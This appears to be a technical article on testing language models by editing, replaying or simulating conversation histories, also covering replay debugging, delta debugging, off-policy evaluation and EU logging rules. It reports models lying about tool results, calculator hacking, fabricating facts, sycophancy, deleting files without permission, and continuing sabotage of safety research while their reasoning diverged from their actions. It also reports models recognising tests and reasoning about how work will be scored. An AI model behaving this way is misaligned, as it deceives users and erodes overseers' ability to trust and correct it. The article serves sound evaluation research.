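Inspect, a program for running evaluations, could introduce another clue by adding a hidden tag to the end of each GPT-5.2 message it reloaded. Researchers could not see the tags in the program's normal transcript view, but Opus 4.5 received them and sometimes cited them as evidence that it hadn't written the messages. Removing the tags shifted its answers on chats by 24 percentage points. Its answers on coding runs shifted by 8.5 points in the opposite direction, but with only 47 runs that could be chance.

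Models seldom mention that their earlier turns were supplied unless someone asks. Wang and colleagues took 198 conversations from public datasets, replaced one assistant turn in each with text from another source, and tested 14 models. Opus 4.6 was the best at rating how suspicious a turn looked. Given one replaced turn and one original, it would rate the replaced one as more suspicious about 80% of the time. But when the researchers only asked the models to continue the conversations, every model mentioned tampering in fewer than 1% of its replies. The tested models had not written the original turns either, so the ratings measure whether a model notices a change of writer, not whether it recognises its own writing.

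In one of these conversations, a user was upset about a Holocaust denier, and one of the model's earlier turns had been replaced with an apology for not knowing the software LangChain. When asked, Claude Sonnet 4 rated the chance of tampering at 100 out of 100. When told to continue the conversation, it responded to the user's distress and ignored the stray message. *Prefill awareness*, an earlier post by Africa, Souly and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, also found that models rarely raised the subject themselves. Testers therefore can't assume that a history looked natural to a model because the model didn't comment on it.

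### Newer models

Wang and colleagues tested models only up to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, and the evidence on later models concerns related abilities. Anthropic reports in its assessment of Claude Sonnet 5 that the model is slightly more susceptible to prefills than Sonnet 4.6, though better on most other measures of alignment. Susceptibility has more to do with failing to resist a prefill than with failing to detect it, so this result is at least a reason not to assume that each new model will resist prefills more.

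Models may be getting better at noticing supplied turns. *Section 7*, a set of online notes on Anthropic's report about Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test in which models had to tell real user messages from ones a model had made up. Mythos Preview scored 0.35 above chance, compared with 0.19 for Opus 4.6 and 0.13 for Sonnet 4.6. A model that is good at spotting fake user messages may also be good at spotting fake assistant messages, which the test did not include.

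### Making supplied turns more like the model's own

The most effective remedy that Wang and colleagues tried was to have the tested model write the supplied text after seeing five of its own ordinary replies. The table shows how often Opus 4.5 then detected opposing texts.

| Where the text was | Without examples | With five examples |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 34% | 6% |
| Start of the reply | 35% | 0% |
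| Complete past turn | 9% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved even more as a source of convincing text. The detection rate for its text fell from 89% to 4% for reasoning and from 66% to 3% for the start of a reply. Resistance also fell in the Claude models, but by less. This makes sense if resistance comes mainly from a model's preferences, since hiding who wrote an argument doesn't make the model agree with it.

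Having a different model imitate the style is not a good substitute. In the tests with replaced turns, several models found such imitations slightly more suspicious than ordinary text from another model, perhaps because imitation leaves its own traces.

Hidden tags are easier to deal with. Wang and colleagues recommend inspecting the raw requests sent to the model, since the transcript on the tester's screen may omit parts of them. They also recommend reporting detection and resistance separately. To measure detection, the tester should also ask the same question about genuine turns. Otherwise, a model that always denies having written its earlier turns will appear to detect the supplied ones.

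In the kettle experiment, the tester can check premise 4 without asking the model whether it wrote the message. If the model sometimes gives the 60-day deadline by itself, the tester can collect those conversations and make a copy of each, replacing the model's own message with the handwritten one. The model then continues both versions. If it approves about 90% of refunds in each, the handwritten message is an adequate substitute for a real mistake, even if the model would answer, when asked, that it had not written it. With 160 runs of each version, the 95% interval for the difference would be about ±7 percentage points.

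If the model never makes the mistake by itself, this comparison is impossible. The tester can still show the model five of its own customer-service replies and have it write a message with the false deadline in the same style. This should at least make it harder for the model to notice that the message was supplied.

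## Giving different models the same history

A tester can also give the same history to different models. If they approve the refund in the kettle conversation at different rates, the differences come from the models, but the result does not show which turn mattered.

The ranking also holds only for this history, and the strictest model here might be the most generous with another complaint. The models start on unequal terms, because at most one of them wrote the assistant's messages. That model may still have its hidden reasoning from the earlier turns, which the others cannot use. As with edited histories, the remedy is to remove that reasoning from every run.

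With enough histories from real use, the same design can forecast how often a new model will misbehave once people are using it.

### Simulating a release

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, use this method at OpenAI to forecast how often an unreleased model will misbehave. They take a conversation between a ChatGPT user and an older model, pick one of the user's messages at random, and delete everything after it. The unreleased model writes the next reply, and a language model grades that reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of replies that show each kind is the forecast. After the release, the researchers grade real replies in the same way and compare the rates.

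The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, held between August 2025 and March 2026. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 are the best test because they were fixed before the researchers looked at the outcomes, although the researchers had improved their software after the release. The table gives four of these forecasts as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
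|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about what a tool did or returned | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Stating as fact what its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted the threefold rise in lying about tools almost exactly. It predicted that fabricated facts would become rarer, but they became more common. Its forecast for calculator hacking, which means using the web browser as a calculator while appearing to search for something, was 21 times too low.

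### How much the forecasts add

Across three releases, 13 rates of disallowed content, such as hate or sexual material, changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly for 12 of them (92%). OpenAI's existing test, which uses prompts that made earlier models misbehave, was correct for 7 (54%). When smaller changes are included, the simulation was correct for 20 of 27 and the existing test for 16.

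The forecasts also correlate strongly with the actual rates (*r* = 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, over 60 pairs), and OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold. But some of these behaviours are a hundred times as common as others whichever model is answering, which alone produces a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 between forecast and actual rates, compared with about 0.87 when GPT-5.2's old rates are used as the forecast.

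Assuming that nothing will change is therefore hard to beat. The simulation was closer than that assumption for 11 of GPT-5.4's 20 behaviours, but its average score was no better. It was closer for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for 3 of the other 9. However, assuming no change works badly by definition when changes are large, and nobody knows before a release which behaviours will change that much. A forecast of a large change is useful as a warning, but OpenAI concedes that occasional large errors make it hard to know whether to believe such a forecast.

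The simulation can also reveal behaviour that nobody was looking for. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that an automated search of the simulated replies would have caught it before release. They knew of no other new kind of misalignment in this traffic, so the search has been tested on only one case, after the behaviour was already known.

### Two sources of error

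Let *r*(X → Y) be the rate of a behaviour when model X continues histories from model Y's deployment, and *r*(X) the rate in X's own real use. The forecast for GPT-5.4 is then *r*(5.4 → 5.2). The researchers also ran GPT-5.4 on histories from its own deployment, which lets them split the error into two factors:

*r*(5.4 → 5.2) / *r*(5.4) = [*r*(5.4 → 5.2) / *r*(5.4 → 5.4)] × [*r*(5.4 → 5.4) / *r*(5.4)]

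The first factor, the prefix error, compares two runs that use the same model and software and differ only in the source of their histories. The second, the environment error, reflects the difference between the simulation and the live service. Its value comes from a large-scale unedited replay and would be 1 in a perfect simulation. The two errors can cancel, since a prefix error of 2 and an environment error of ½ multiply to 1, which would give a perfect forecast.

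The environment caused most of the largest errors, including most of the 21-fold one. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was their sampling software, which differed from the live service's. They have since fixed it.

They also found that rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. Changes to the system prompt may explain some of this variation, but it is still a reason to compare two models on the same histories instead of on their own live traffic, where a change in what people ask could look like a change in the model.

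### Histories written by a sibling

The prefix error is also evidence about premises 3 and 4. GPT-5.2 wrote the assistant's messages in one set of histories, and GPT-5.4 wrote them in the other. The users' requests also differed between the sets. Together, these two differences changed none of the 20 rates by more than a factor of about 2.5, though their effects could have partly offset each other. So for estimating how often a model misbehaves in ordinary chats, messages written by a closely related model are a tolerable substitute for the model's own.

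This does not justify writing the messages by hand. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 come from the same developer and the same series, so they probably write alike. The users were replying to what GPT-5.2 actually wrote, so nothing in the conversation is out of place, unlike "Great" after the kettle edit. Some of the histories may contain no assistant message, because the randomly chosen user message can be the first. A handwritten false deadline has none of these advantages, and there may be no overlap, because the model might never have written it. An average over hundreds of thousands of chats could also hide a large effect in the few where it matters who wrote the earlier turns.

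### Whether the simulation looks like a test

Models may behave better when they recognise a test. To check whether the simulated conversations were recognisable as tests, the researchers had a separate copy of GPT-5.2 classify each complete conversation as real use or an evaluation. It labelled 5.12% of the simulated conversations and 5.38% of the real ones as evaluations. For standard tests, including maths competitions and programming benchmarks, the figure was between 98.9% and 100%. Those tests often contained obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named solution.py.

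The researchers also looked for metagaming, which is reasoning about how someone will check or score the work. It appeared in 0.076% of simulated conversations, 0.12% of real ones, and between 0.84% and 76% of runs in the standard tests.

In this comparison, GPT-5.2 continued histories from its own deployment. The figures are good evidence that the simulation doesn't resemble a test, but they don't show whether GPT-5.2 would notice that another model had written its earlier turns.

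### Simulating the tools

An agent's run is harder to simulate because its steps depend on files and websites that have since changed. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model write the tool results. They gave this simulator the original run, the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool calls and their results, and read-only access to network services.

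The researchers tested the method on about 120,000 runs in which OpenAI employees had used coding agents. A judge model had to tell the real ending of a run from a simulated one. The judge wrongly picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of this help and 49.5% when it had all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A better judge might still find differences, but when GPT-5.4 repeated its own runs, the rates of misbehaviour also matched the original rates reasonably well.

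The original run helps most when the new model does roughly what the old one did, because the simulator can then reuse the recorded results. When the new model acts differently, the simulator has to invent more of the results. Unfortunately, those runs are also the most useful for learning how the two models differ.

### Public conversations

Outsiders cannot see OpenAI's logs, so the researchers repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the replies in 2023 and 2024. The average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for recent OpenAI conversations. Using WildChat, they also correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

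*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking about as often on these old histories as in real use. The older models' turns are unlikely to contain examples of it, so the behaviour seems to come from GPT-5.1 itself. The design best supports conclusions of this kind.

With WildChat, the errors were about 37 times as large for six behaviours connected with tools and long tasks as for the rest. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting, so they provide little evidence about how a model handles a long history that it didn't write.

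Sheahan and Carroll also gave 10,000 of the histories to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply was misaligned in any way. None of the 15 had written the earlier replies, so none had the advantage of continuing its own text, though OpenAI's models are related to the models that wrote them. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that uses invented scenarios to provoke misbehaviour, and the two methods ranked these models almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.97). Both methods may be measuring general quality more than the serious misbehaviour Petri is meant to find. GPT-5.4 may also have favoured OpenAI's models, but using a different OpenAI model as the judge hardly changed the order.

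### Conversations that have already gone wrong

Random histories rarely contain rare situations. OpenAI does not expect its simulation to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. Anthropic met a similar limit when it reviewed Claude Mythos Preview before letting its staff use the model as an agent. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), the 24-hour review included running it on a week of real prompts from the company's own coding agents, but the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, in actual use.

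Testers can avoid this problem by choosing histories in which the rare situation has already arisen. Anthropic does this with real conversations about suicide, self-harm and other mental health struggles that users shared through a feedback button. Older Claude models wrote the earlier replies and sometimes handled the conversation badly. A newer model takes over partway through. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 73% and the older Opus 4.1 36%.

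Anthropic says that a model reads the earlier replies as its own and tries to stay consistent with them, which makes it harder to change course. The test does not check this explanation. A model might instead do badly because the user is in a worse state by then. To separate the two explanations, a tester would also have to vary the history, for example by replacing the poor replies with good ones and keeping the user's messages.

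The choice of conversations can also favour one model. Suppose an old and a new model each go wrong in 10% of conversations, but never in the same ones. If testers use only the conversations in which the old model went wrong, the new model gets a perfect score. Anthropic acknowledges this bias in a related test. It also affects Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), in which Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview continued conversations where earlier Claude models had been sycophantic. The new models were less sycophantic than their predecessors, but some of the improvement could come from the selection.

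One remedy is to collect failures from every model in the comparison. Anthropic did this for destructive acts by coding agents, such as deleting files without permission. It took sessions in which Opus 4.6 or a version of Mythos Preview had done something destructive, cut each one off just before the act, and had both models choose the next action. Mythos Preview was less destructive on both sets of sessions, but how much less depended heavily on which model had produced them. This is much less reassuring than OpenAI's small prefix error. The selection may explain the difference, since each set contained only sessions in which the model that produced them had acted destructively.

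Although a destructive act had occurred at that exact point in the recording, both models repeated it less than half the time. The lower rate is probably regression to the mean again.

### Continuing is not starting

Sabotage-continuation tests are the most extreme use of this approach. An outside group, which Anthropic does not name, tested whether Claude models would undermine AI safety research when working as research agents. The agent started normally in one part of the test, and in the other it took over a run that already contained small acts of sabotage. The testers recorded how often it actively continued the sabotage in this second part.

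| Model | Continued the sabotage |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, earlier version | 12% |
| Mythos Preview, later version | 7% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 4% |
| Opus 4.6 | 3% |

When Mythos Preview began normally, the testers saw no sabotage at all. The 12% is therefore not an estimate of how often it would sabotage research. It is the chance of one event given another, and the test supplies the first event for free. If *s* is the chance that a model starts sabotaging and *c* the chance that it carries on after starting, then

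P(sustained sabotage) = *s* × *c*.

The test does not measure *s*, which can easily matter more than the continuation rate. Suppose one model starts sabotage in 1 run out of 100,000 and continues 12% of the time, while another starts in 1 run out of 1,000 and continues 3% of the time. The second looks four times safer in the test, but it commits sustained sabotage in 30 runs per million, compared with 1.2 for the first.

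The supplied beginning may not even give the right value of *c*. When a model starts sabotage by itself, the situation that led it to start would probably also encourage it to continue. The testers' runs may include many situations in which the model would never have started, which would make the measured rate too low. The rate would also be too low for a model that disowns misaligned turns. But the supplied acts could serve as an example to imitate, which would make a model that never produces such an example by itself look more dangerous than it is.

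Models that are less sycophantic in their own conversations can still fail to correct sycophancy in a history they are given. When Anthropic had its models continue a broad set of older conversations in which Claude might have been sycophantic, Opus 4.5 corrected course only 10% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 37%. In simulated conversations they conducted themselves, all three scored 70% to 85% lower for sycophancy than Opus 4.1. Anthropic attributes Haiku's better recovery to training that encouraged it to push back, sometimes more than users would like. The 10% figure is hard to interpret because Anthropic had not selected the conversations for bad replies, so some may have needed no correction.

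Starting the test at the first message avoids the problem, because any earlier mistakes in the conversation are then the model's own. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports tests of this kind for self-harm, with Claude Opus 4.6 playing the user throughout. Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately in 60% of conversations without a system prompt and in 94% with the one Anthropic uses on its website. These figures reflect both how likely the model is to go wrong and how likely it is to recover, but they depend on how realistic the simulated user is. They also show that a comparison between models can depend on the system prompt, which is part of the history too.

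The outside testers checked whether their runs seemed artificial. When they asked the models to distinguish real runs from runs made with the continuation test's software, Opus 4.6 was right 80% of the time and Mythos Preview 74%. Mythos Preview wrote that it might be in a test in only 2.2% of the continuation runs, but it may have suspected this more often. Its written reasoning was also a poor guide to its behaviour. In 65% of the runs where it continued the sabotage, what it did or told the user did not match its reasoning, compared with 5% for Opus 4.6.

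A continuation rate is useful in practice when one model takes over from another, as when a company upgrades its agent in the middle of a long task. If the old model has begun to falsify results, the company needs to know whether the new one will report the falsification or continue it. The new model would actually receive such a history, so it doesn't matter that it would not have written that history itself.

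## Record and replay in software and in logged decisions

Programmers had trouble repeating a run long before language models existed. A browser might crash during a test, then work when a developer runs the same test again. One remedy is to record the run in enough detail that a computer can repeat it exactly. Programmers have also automated the search for the part of an input that causes a crash, and companies use logs of past decisions to estimate what other decisions would have achieved. Each method resembles an experiment with a conversation history, but relies on conditions that often don't hold in conversations.

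### Repeating a program exactly

A processor that gets the same data and instructions nearly always does the same thing. Runs of a program differ mainly because of what reaches it from outside, such as the contents of a file, a message from the network, or when the operating system interrupts it. *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) describes rr, a debugging tool that began at Mozilla. rr logs everything that enters the program from outside, then runs the program's code again with the logged inputs.

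Most inputs arrive through system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system. During recording, rr lets each call go ahead and saves the result. During replay, it stops the program just before the call, skips the call, and copies the saved result into memory. The replayed program therefore doesn't open any files or send any messages.

Interruptions are harder to reproduce, because each must arrive at the same instruction as before. rr finds that instruction by counting the conditional branches (points where the program can go one way or another) that the processor has passed, and by comparing the values in the processor's registers with the recorded ones. It also runs only one thread of the program at a time, because threads writing to the same memory at once could give a different result in each run.

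The replay then matches the original almost down to the last bit of memory, and a developer can watch the same crash as often as necessary. Recording a set of Firefox tests took 1.49 times as long as running them normally, and replaying them took 1.01 times as long. The slowdown is much greater for programs that do many things in parallel. Recording a large program's build, which started more than 2,000 short processes, took 7.85 times as long as running it normally.

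A small error in a replay may have no visible effect until much later, so rr constantly checks that the replay is still consistent with the recording. Canale and Soulis take a similar precaution when they restore an agent's run.

### What carries over to a conversation

The messages are the easiest part of a recorded conversation to replay faithfully. The tester can resend them exactly as recorded, although the provider may have dropped the hidden reasoning that went with them.

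The model's reply is harder to replay. The tester can supply the recorded reply, as rr supplies the recorded contents of a file, but then the model makes no decision. If the tester calls the model again, most hosted services may return a different reply, even at temperature 0. Shah, whose tool borrows rr's approach, treats the model call as the one input that nobody can make deterministic. The tool stores the model's output and reports how often a repeated call leads to the same action.

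A more basic difference is that rr replays a run unchanged, whereas a causal experiment has to change something. After the change, the run may need information that nobody recorded. For example, if the kettle assistant looked up the order in the recorded run but requests the customer's store-credit balance after the edit, the log contains no answer to that request.

A recording can lack results that a replay needs even when nothing has been edited. *DistDebug-Bench* (2026) compares two attempts by the same model to diagnose the same bug in ZooKeeper, a program that coordinates groups of servers. In one, the model searched the logs for messages about elections between servers, opened the code that manages connections, and blamed the wrong component. In the other, it searched the same logs for errors, opened a different file, and found the faulty part. Each attempt needed search results and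 code that a recording of the other would lack.

When the recorded results run out, the tester can call the real tool, have another model simulate it (as OpenAI does), or end the run. Calling the real tool might, for example, refund a customer twice. Shah's demonstrations avoid this risk by using only mock tools.

### Searching for the part that matters

An exact recording doesn't show which part of the input caused a failure. Delta debugging looks for that part by removing pieces of the input and testing what is left. *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* (Zeller and Hildebrandt, 2002) applies it to a crash in Mozilla's browser that followed 95 user actions. Delta debugging reduced the actions to three: opening the print dialogue, pressing the mouse button on "Print", and releasing it. It also reduced the web page being printed from 896 lines to a single tag.

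The procedure works as follows:

1. Split the input into two halves and test each half alone. If one of them still fails, keep it and start again.
2. If neither fails, split the input into smaller pieces. Test each piece alone, then test the input with each piece removed.
3. Whenever a smaller input still fails, continue with that one.
4. Stop when removing any single remaining part would make the failure disappear.

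Zeller and Hildebrandt call the result 1-minimal. An even smaller failing input may exist, because the procedure does not try every combination of removals.

Suppose the assistant in a longer kettle conversation wrote four messages before the final decision:

1. "Returns are accepted within 60 days."
2. "Our shop is open on Sundays."
3. "Unopened items get a full refund."
4. "Refunds take five days to arrive."

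The tester neutralises messages instead of deleting them, leaves the customer's messages unchanged, and counts a refund as the failure. We assume for now that the model always gives the same answer to the same history, and approves the refund only if the history contains both of the original messages 1 and 3.

| Test | Messages kept | Refund? | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 | No | Try the other half |
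| 2 | 3, 4 | No | Split into single messages |
| 3 to 6 | Each message alone | No | Remove one message at a time |
| 7 | 2, 3, 4 | No | Put message 1 back |
| 8 | 1, 3, 4 | Yes | Discard message 2 |
| 9 | 1, 4 | No | Put message 3 back |
| 10 | 1, 3 | Yes | Discard message 4 and stop |

The procedure has found two turns that matter only together, though it doesn't divide the credit between them as Shapley values do.

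The procedure gives misleading results for other interactions. If either message were enough by itself, the model would approve the refund in test 1, and the procedure would reduce the conversation to message 1 and leave out message 3. Similarly, Mozilla's web page contained several tags of the kind that caused the crash, but the program reported only one.

A later message can also cancel an earlier one. Suppose message 3 instead corrects the deadline to 30 days, and message 4 offers a refund anyway as goodwill. Test 1 removes the correction, so the model approves the refund because of the false deadline. The procedure then identifies message 1 as the cause, although the assistant had withdrawn it in the real conversation. Zeller's *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, an earlier version of the paper, gives a similar example in which the procedure identifies a web tag as the cause although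 a later tag had properly closed it.

The shortened input may also fail for a different reason from the original. When the customer asks "can I return it?", the neutral reply "Acknowledged" could look like a yes. Zeller handled this problem by counting a crash only if it happened at the same place in the program as the original. For one program, this stricter test raised the minimal input from 2,121 to 6,749 characters. A refund has no equivalent of a crash location, so a tester would have to judge whether the model gave it for the same reason.

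### When the test itself is random

Suppose the model approves 90% of refunds when messages 1 and 3 are both present and 20% otherwise. If the tester runs each test once, the procedure finds the right pair only about 15% of the time. A single chance approval in test 1 makes the procedure discard message 3 permanently.

*How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) uses delta debugging to shorten the worked examples in a prompt, and accepts a cut only if the model gives the same matching output on a second run. Requiring each cut to pass twice would raise the success rate in the kettle example to about 56%. Running each test 20 times and taking the majority result would raise it above 99%, but would take about 200 runs.

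A majority rule still misses partial effects. If neutralising a message lowered the approval rate from 90% to 60%, the procedure would discard that message as irrelevant. Delta debugging is therefore better at finding candidates than at measuring their effects. *DDOR* (2026) uses it to find phrases that make models refuse harmless requests. It isolated the words "create misleading" in a question about writing a misleading email for a security training exercise. A tester could find candidate turns in the same way, then measure their effects by comparing edited and unedited replays.

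### Learning from decisions already made

Logs can sometimes show how a different policy would have performed, without anyone running it. In 2009 Yahoo's front page featured one news story at a time from a pool of about 20. The log recorded whether a visitor clicked on the featured story, but not whether the same visitor would have clicked on another. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) shows how to use such a log to test a new way of choosing stories.

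Yahoo had chosen the story at random for some visitors. For each of these visits, the researchers checked which story the new policy would have chosen. If it matched the story the visitor saw, they kept the visit and its result. Otherwise they discarded the visit. They call this the replay method, although it doesn't run anything again.

With *K* equally likely stories, each visit has a 1/*K* chance of a match, whichever story the new policy prefers. The matching visits are therefore a fair sample, and their click rate is an unbiased estimate of the new policy's click rate. Collecting *T* matches takes *KT* logged visits on average. With 20 stories, Yahoo's log of about 40 million visits would yield about 2 million matches.

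The proof assumes that visits are independent and come from the same distribution. Yahoo's data did not quite meet this assumption, because the available stories changed over time and the site sometimes forced a particular story into the slot. The estimates were still very close to the click rates that Yahoo measured on live visitors.

Most systems don't choose at random with equal probabilities. Importance weighting corrects for this by giving each logged decision the weight

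*w* = P(action | situation, new policy) / P(action | situation, old policy).

Suppose a shop has logged 1,000 refund decisions in similar cases, along with each customer's satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 1. It wants to know how satisfied customers would be under a stricter policy.

| Decision | Logged cases | Average satisfaction | Probability, old policy | Probability, new policy | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
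| Approve | 800 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Refuse | 200 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3 |

The estimate for the new policy is

(800 × 0.5 × 0.9 + 200 × 3 × 0.4) / 1,000 = 0.60,

compared with 0.80 under the old one. The 200 refusals now carry most of the weight, which makes the estimate less precise. A common measure of the effective sample size is (Σ*w*)²/Σ*w*², which here gives 1,000²/2,000 = 500 cases.

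The method requires the old policy's probabilities as well as overlap, so the old policy must sometimes have refused a refund.

### Why each further turn costs data

Discarding one visit from Yahoo's log did not affect the next, because the next visit came from a different person. In a conversation, once the new policy would have produced a different reply, the customer's later messages in the log no longer fit, since they were responding to the original reply.

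The replay method can therefore use a whole conversation only if the old and new policies agree at every turn. If the old policy chose at random among four kinds of reply each time, about 2,500 of 10,000 logged conversations would match the new policy for one turn, 625 for two, 156 for three, 39 for four and 10 for five.

Importance weighting keeps every conversation but multiplies together the weights from each of its turns. If every turn offered the same choice as in the shop's example, the weights after five turns would range from 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03 to 3⁵ = 243. The effective sample size would halve with every turn, so 1,000 conversations would give an effective sample of about 31 after five turns and about one after ten.

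Free text makes matches even rarer, because two models seldom write the same message word for word. Researchers can group replies into a few broad types, but they have to assume that differences within a type don't matter.

### A health coach with seven users

Ozolcer and Bae (2025) took this approach in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, with a chat model that gave health advice based on data from people's wearable devices. Seven students used it over several days and rated 280 of its replies. The researchers described each reply only by which tool the model used, if any, and whether its style was concise or detailed. They used importance weighting to compare policies such as always using a tool and never using one.

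Nobody had recorded the model's probabilities for these choices, so Ozolcer and Bae trained classifiers to estimate them from the log. The estimates for tool use were only moderately accurate, which can bias the results. Ozolcer and Bae also capped the weights at 50 to stop a few replies from dominating, though the cap affected at most 0.29% of the weights.

Always using a tool had the highest overall score, 0.304 (95% interval 0.001 to 0.524), compared with 0.044 (−0.045 to 0.198) for never using one. The intervals overlap, and the ranking depends on how the researchers combined their measures. Never using a tool scored slightly higher on users' satisfaction and on the unweighted measure of tool results and engagement. Always using a tool scored higher only when the researchers weighted these parts differently for users with high and low health literacy.

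The log also provided weak evidence that constant tool use would harm people with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities. The evidence is weak because the researchers divided seven users into four groups, an average of fewer than two people per group. The finding is still a reason to look for such differences in a larger study.

Ozolcer and Bae evaluate each turn separately, given the actual conversation up to that point, and "do not claim unbiased long-horizon policy value". They therefore don't estimate what would happen if the coach followed a new policy throughout the conversation. Evaluating turns separately keeps the weights from multiplying across turns, but it leaves out how each reply affects the rest of the conversation.

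### What a log has to contain

Ozolcer and Bae had to reconstruct probabilities that the system could have saved at the time. Mahale proposes a specification that would prevent such gaps. It has twelve requirements in three levels, each building on the one before.

| What the record makes possible | What it has to contain |
|---|---|
| Reconstructing the run | The order and type of the steps, their inputs and outputs, and a fixed rule for scoring the outcome |
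| Rerunning it with a change | The source of the original random numbers, the probabilities at each draw, the model and server versions, which tools are safe to rerun, and the outside data that each tool read |
| Defending the result | Storage for as long as the technical documentation, an account of who holds which part of the run, and effects reported with their sign and the number of excluded cases |

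Many monitoring tools already store enough to reconstruct a run, but rerunning it with a change while keeping the original randomness requires more. Mahale generates each random number from a key that depends only on the run, the step and the repetition number. The software can then reproduce that number after an edit, even if the edited run makes its calls in a different order. Without this, later steps would get fresh randomness, and an idle step could again appear as important as the decisive one.

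Mahale notes that such keys add no overhead if developers plan for them, but can't be added afterwards. Storing the probabilities at each draw is the most demanding requirement. Attribution would still be possible without them, but with wider uncertainty. A team that uses a hosted model generally can't meet either requirement on its own, because the provider controls the sampler.

Rerunning a tool during replay could pay a refund twice, so each tool must carry a label that shows whether rerunning it is harmless, reversible or unsafe. The replay software must block unsafe tools and record each blocked call, so that nobody mistakes a missing result for a result of zero.

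No company has yet tried to meet the specification, and Mahale's cost estimates are untested. He also points out that a complete record makes attribution possible but does not guarantee that the attribution is accurate.

### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to build automatic logging into high-risk AI systems. A shop's refund assistant is unlikely to count as high-risk, but the National Law Review lists credit assessment, employment and education among the uses that do. The requirement was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, the date is 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Loyens & Loeff's summary, *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*.

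Even then, companies may not have to store enough to find out which step caused a decision. Mahale reads the Act as requiring logs that help identify risks and monitor the system as a whole. The Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. A draft European standard on logging could add more detail.

Since 2 August 2026, the Act has let people ask for an explanation of certain decisions based on a high-risk system's output, and has required providers to investigate the causes of serious incidents. The Act's logging duty, which would support both, starts about 16 months later. An explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision, so it doesn't have to identify the step responsible.

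When the logging duties begin, companies will have to keep the logs they control for at least six months, while providers must keep the technical documentation for ten years. Someone who challenges a credit decision after a year may find that the log of the decision has been deleted, even though the documentation still exists.

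## Interventions inside neural networks and in experiments on people

Editing a conversation changes the text a model reads. Researchers who have a model's weights can instead keep the text fixed and change what the model calculates, as Kang and colleagues did with one number in a sum. Psychologists have long controlled what participants hear from other people, and have even presented participants with choices they never made as if they were their own. Both kinds of experiment share problems with edited histories, and some of their remedies apply to edited histories too.

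### Copying a state from one run into another

Activation patching tests whether one part of a network carries a particular piece of information. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". To find where the model represents the landmark, a researcher can:

1. run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations;
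2. run it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite the activations at one place with the saved ones;
3. check whether the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris";
4. repeat this for other places in the network.

The two prompts differ only in the landmark, so if the answer moves towards Paris, the patched place carries information about the landmark. The same procedure would find where the model represents the language if the source were an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence.

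Changing 60 days to 30 in the kettle conversation follows the same logic as patching, but holds less fixed. A patch leaves the text and all of the network's earlier calculations unchanged, so only later calculations can change. The next token's probabilities are calculated without any random draws after the patch, so one run is enough to measure the effect on that prompt. After an edited turn, the model may write several replies before the outcome, each with its own random draws.

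In a conversation, the closest equivalent of a patch is to transplant a whole turn. The tester corrects the deadline, lets the model write its second message, and puts that message into the original conversation in place of the one that promised a full refund. The original conversation still contains the false deadline, so any drop in refunds comes from the new second message.

Patching needs access to a model's internal states, so outsiders can't use it on Claude or on the models that OpenAI keeps closed.

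### Taking a message out and putting it back

Researchers patch in two directions. They can start from a run that shows the behaviour and look for changes that break it, or start from a run without the behaviour and look for changes that restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the two directions can give different answers. Suppose that only the false deadline and the promise of a full refund matter in the kettle conversation.

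| The model approves the refund if the history contains | Neutralise one message in the original | Put one message back after neutralising both |
|---|---|---|
| Both messages | Refund stops | Still no refund |
| At least one of them | Refund continues | Refund returns |

If two messages can each produce the refund alone, neutralising one leaves the other to produce it, so a tester who only neutralises single messages will miss both. Neutralising both and then restoring one at a time reveals them.

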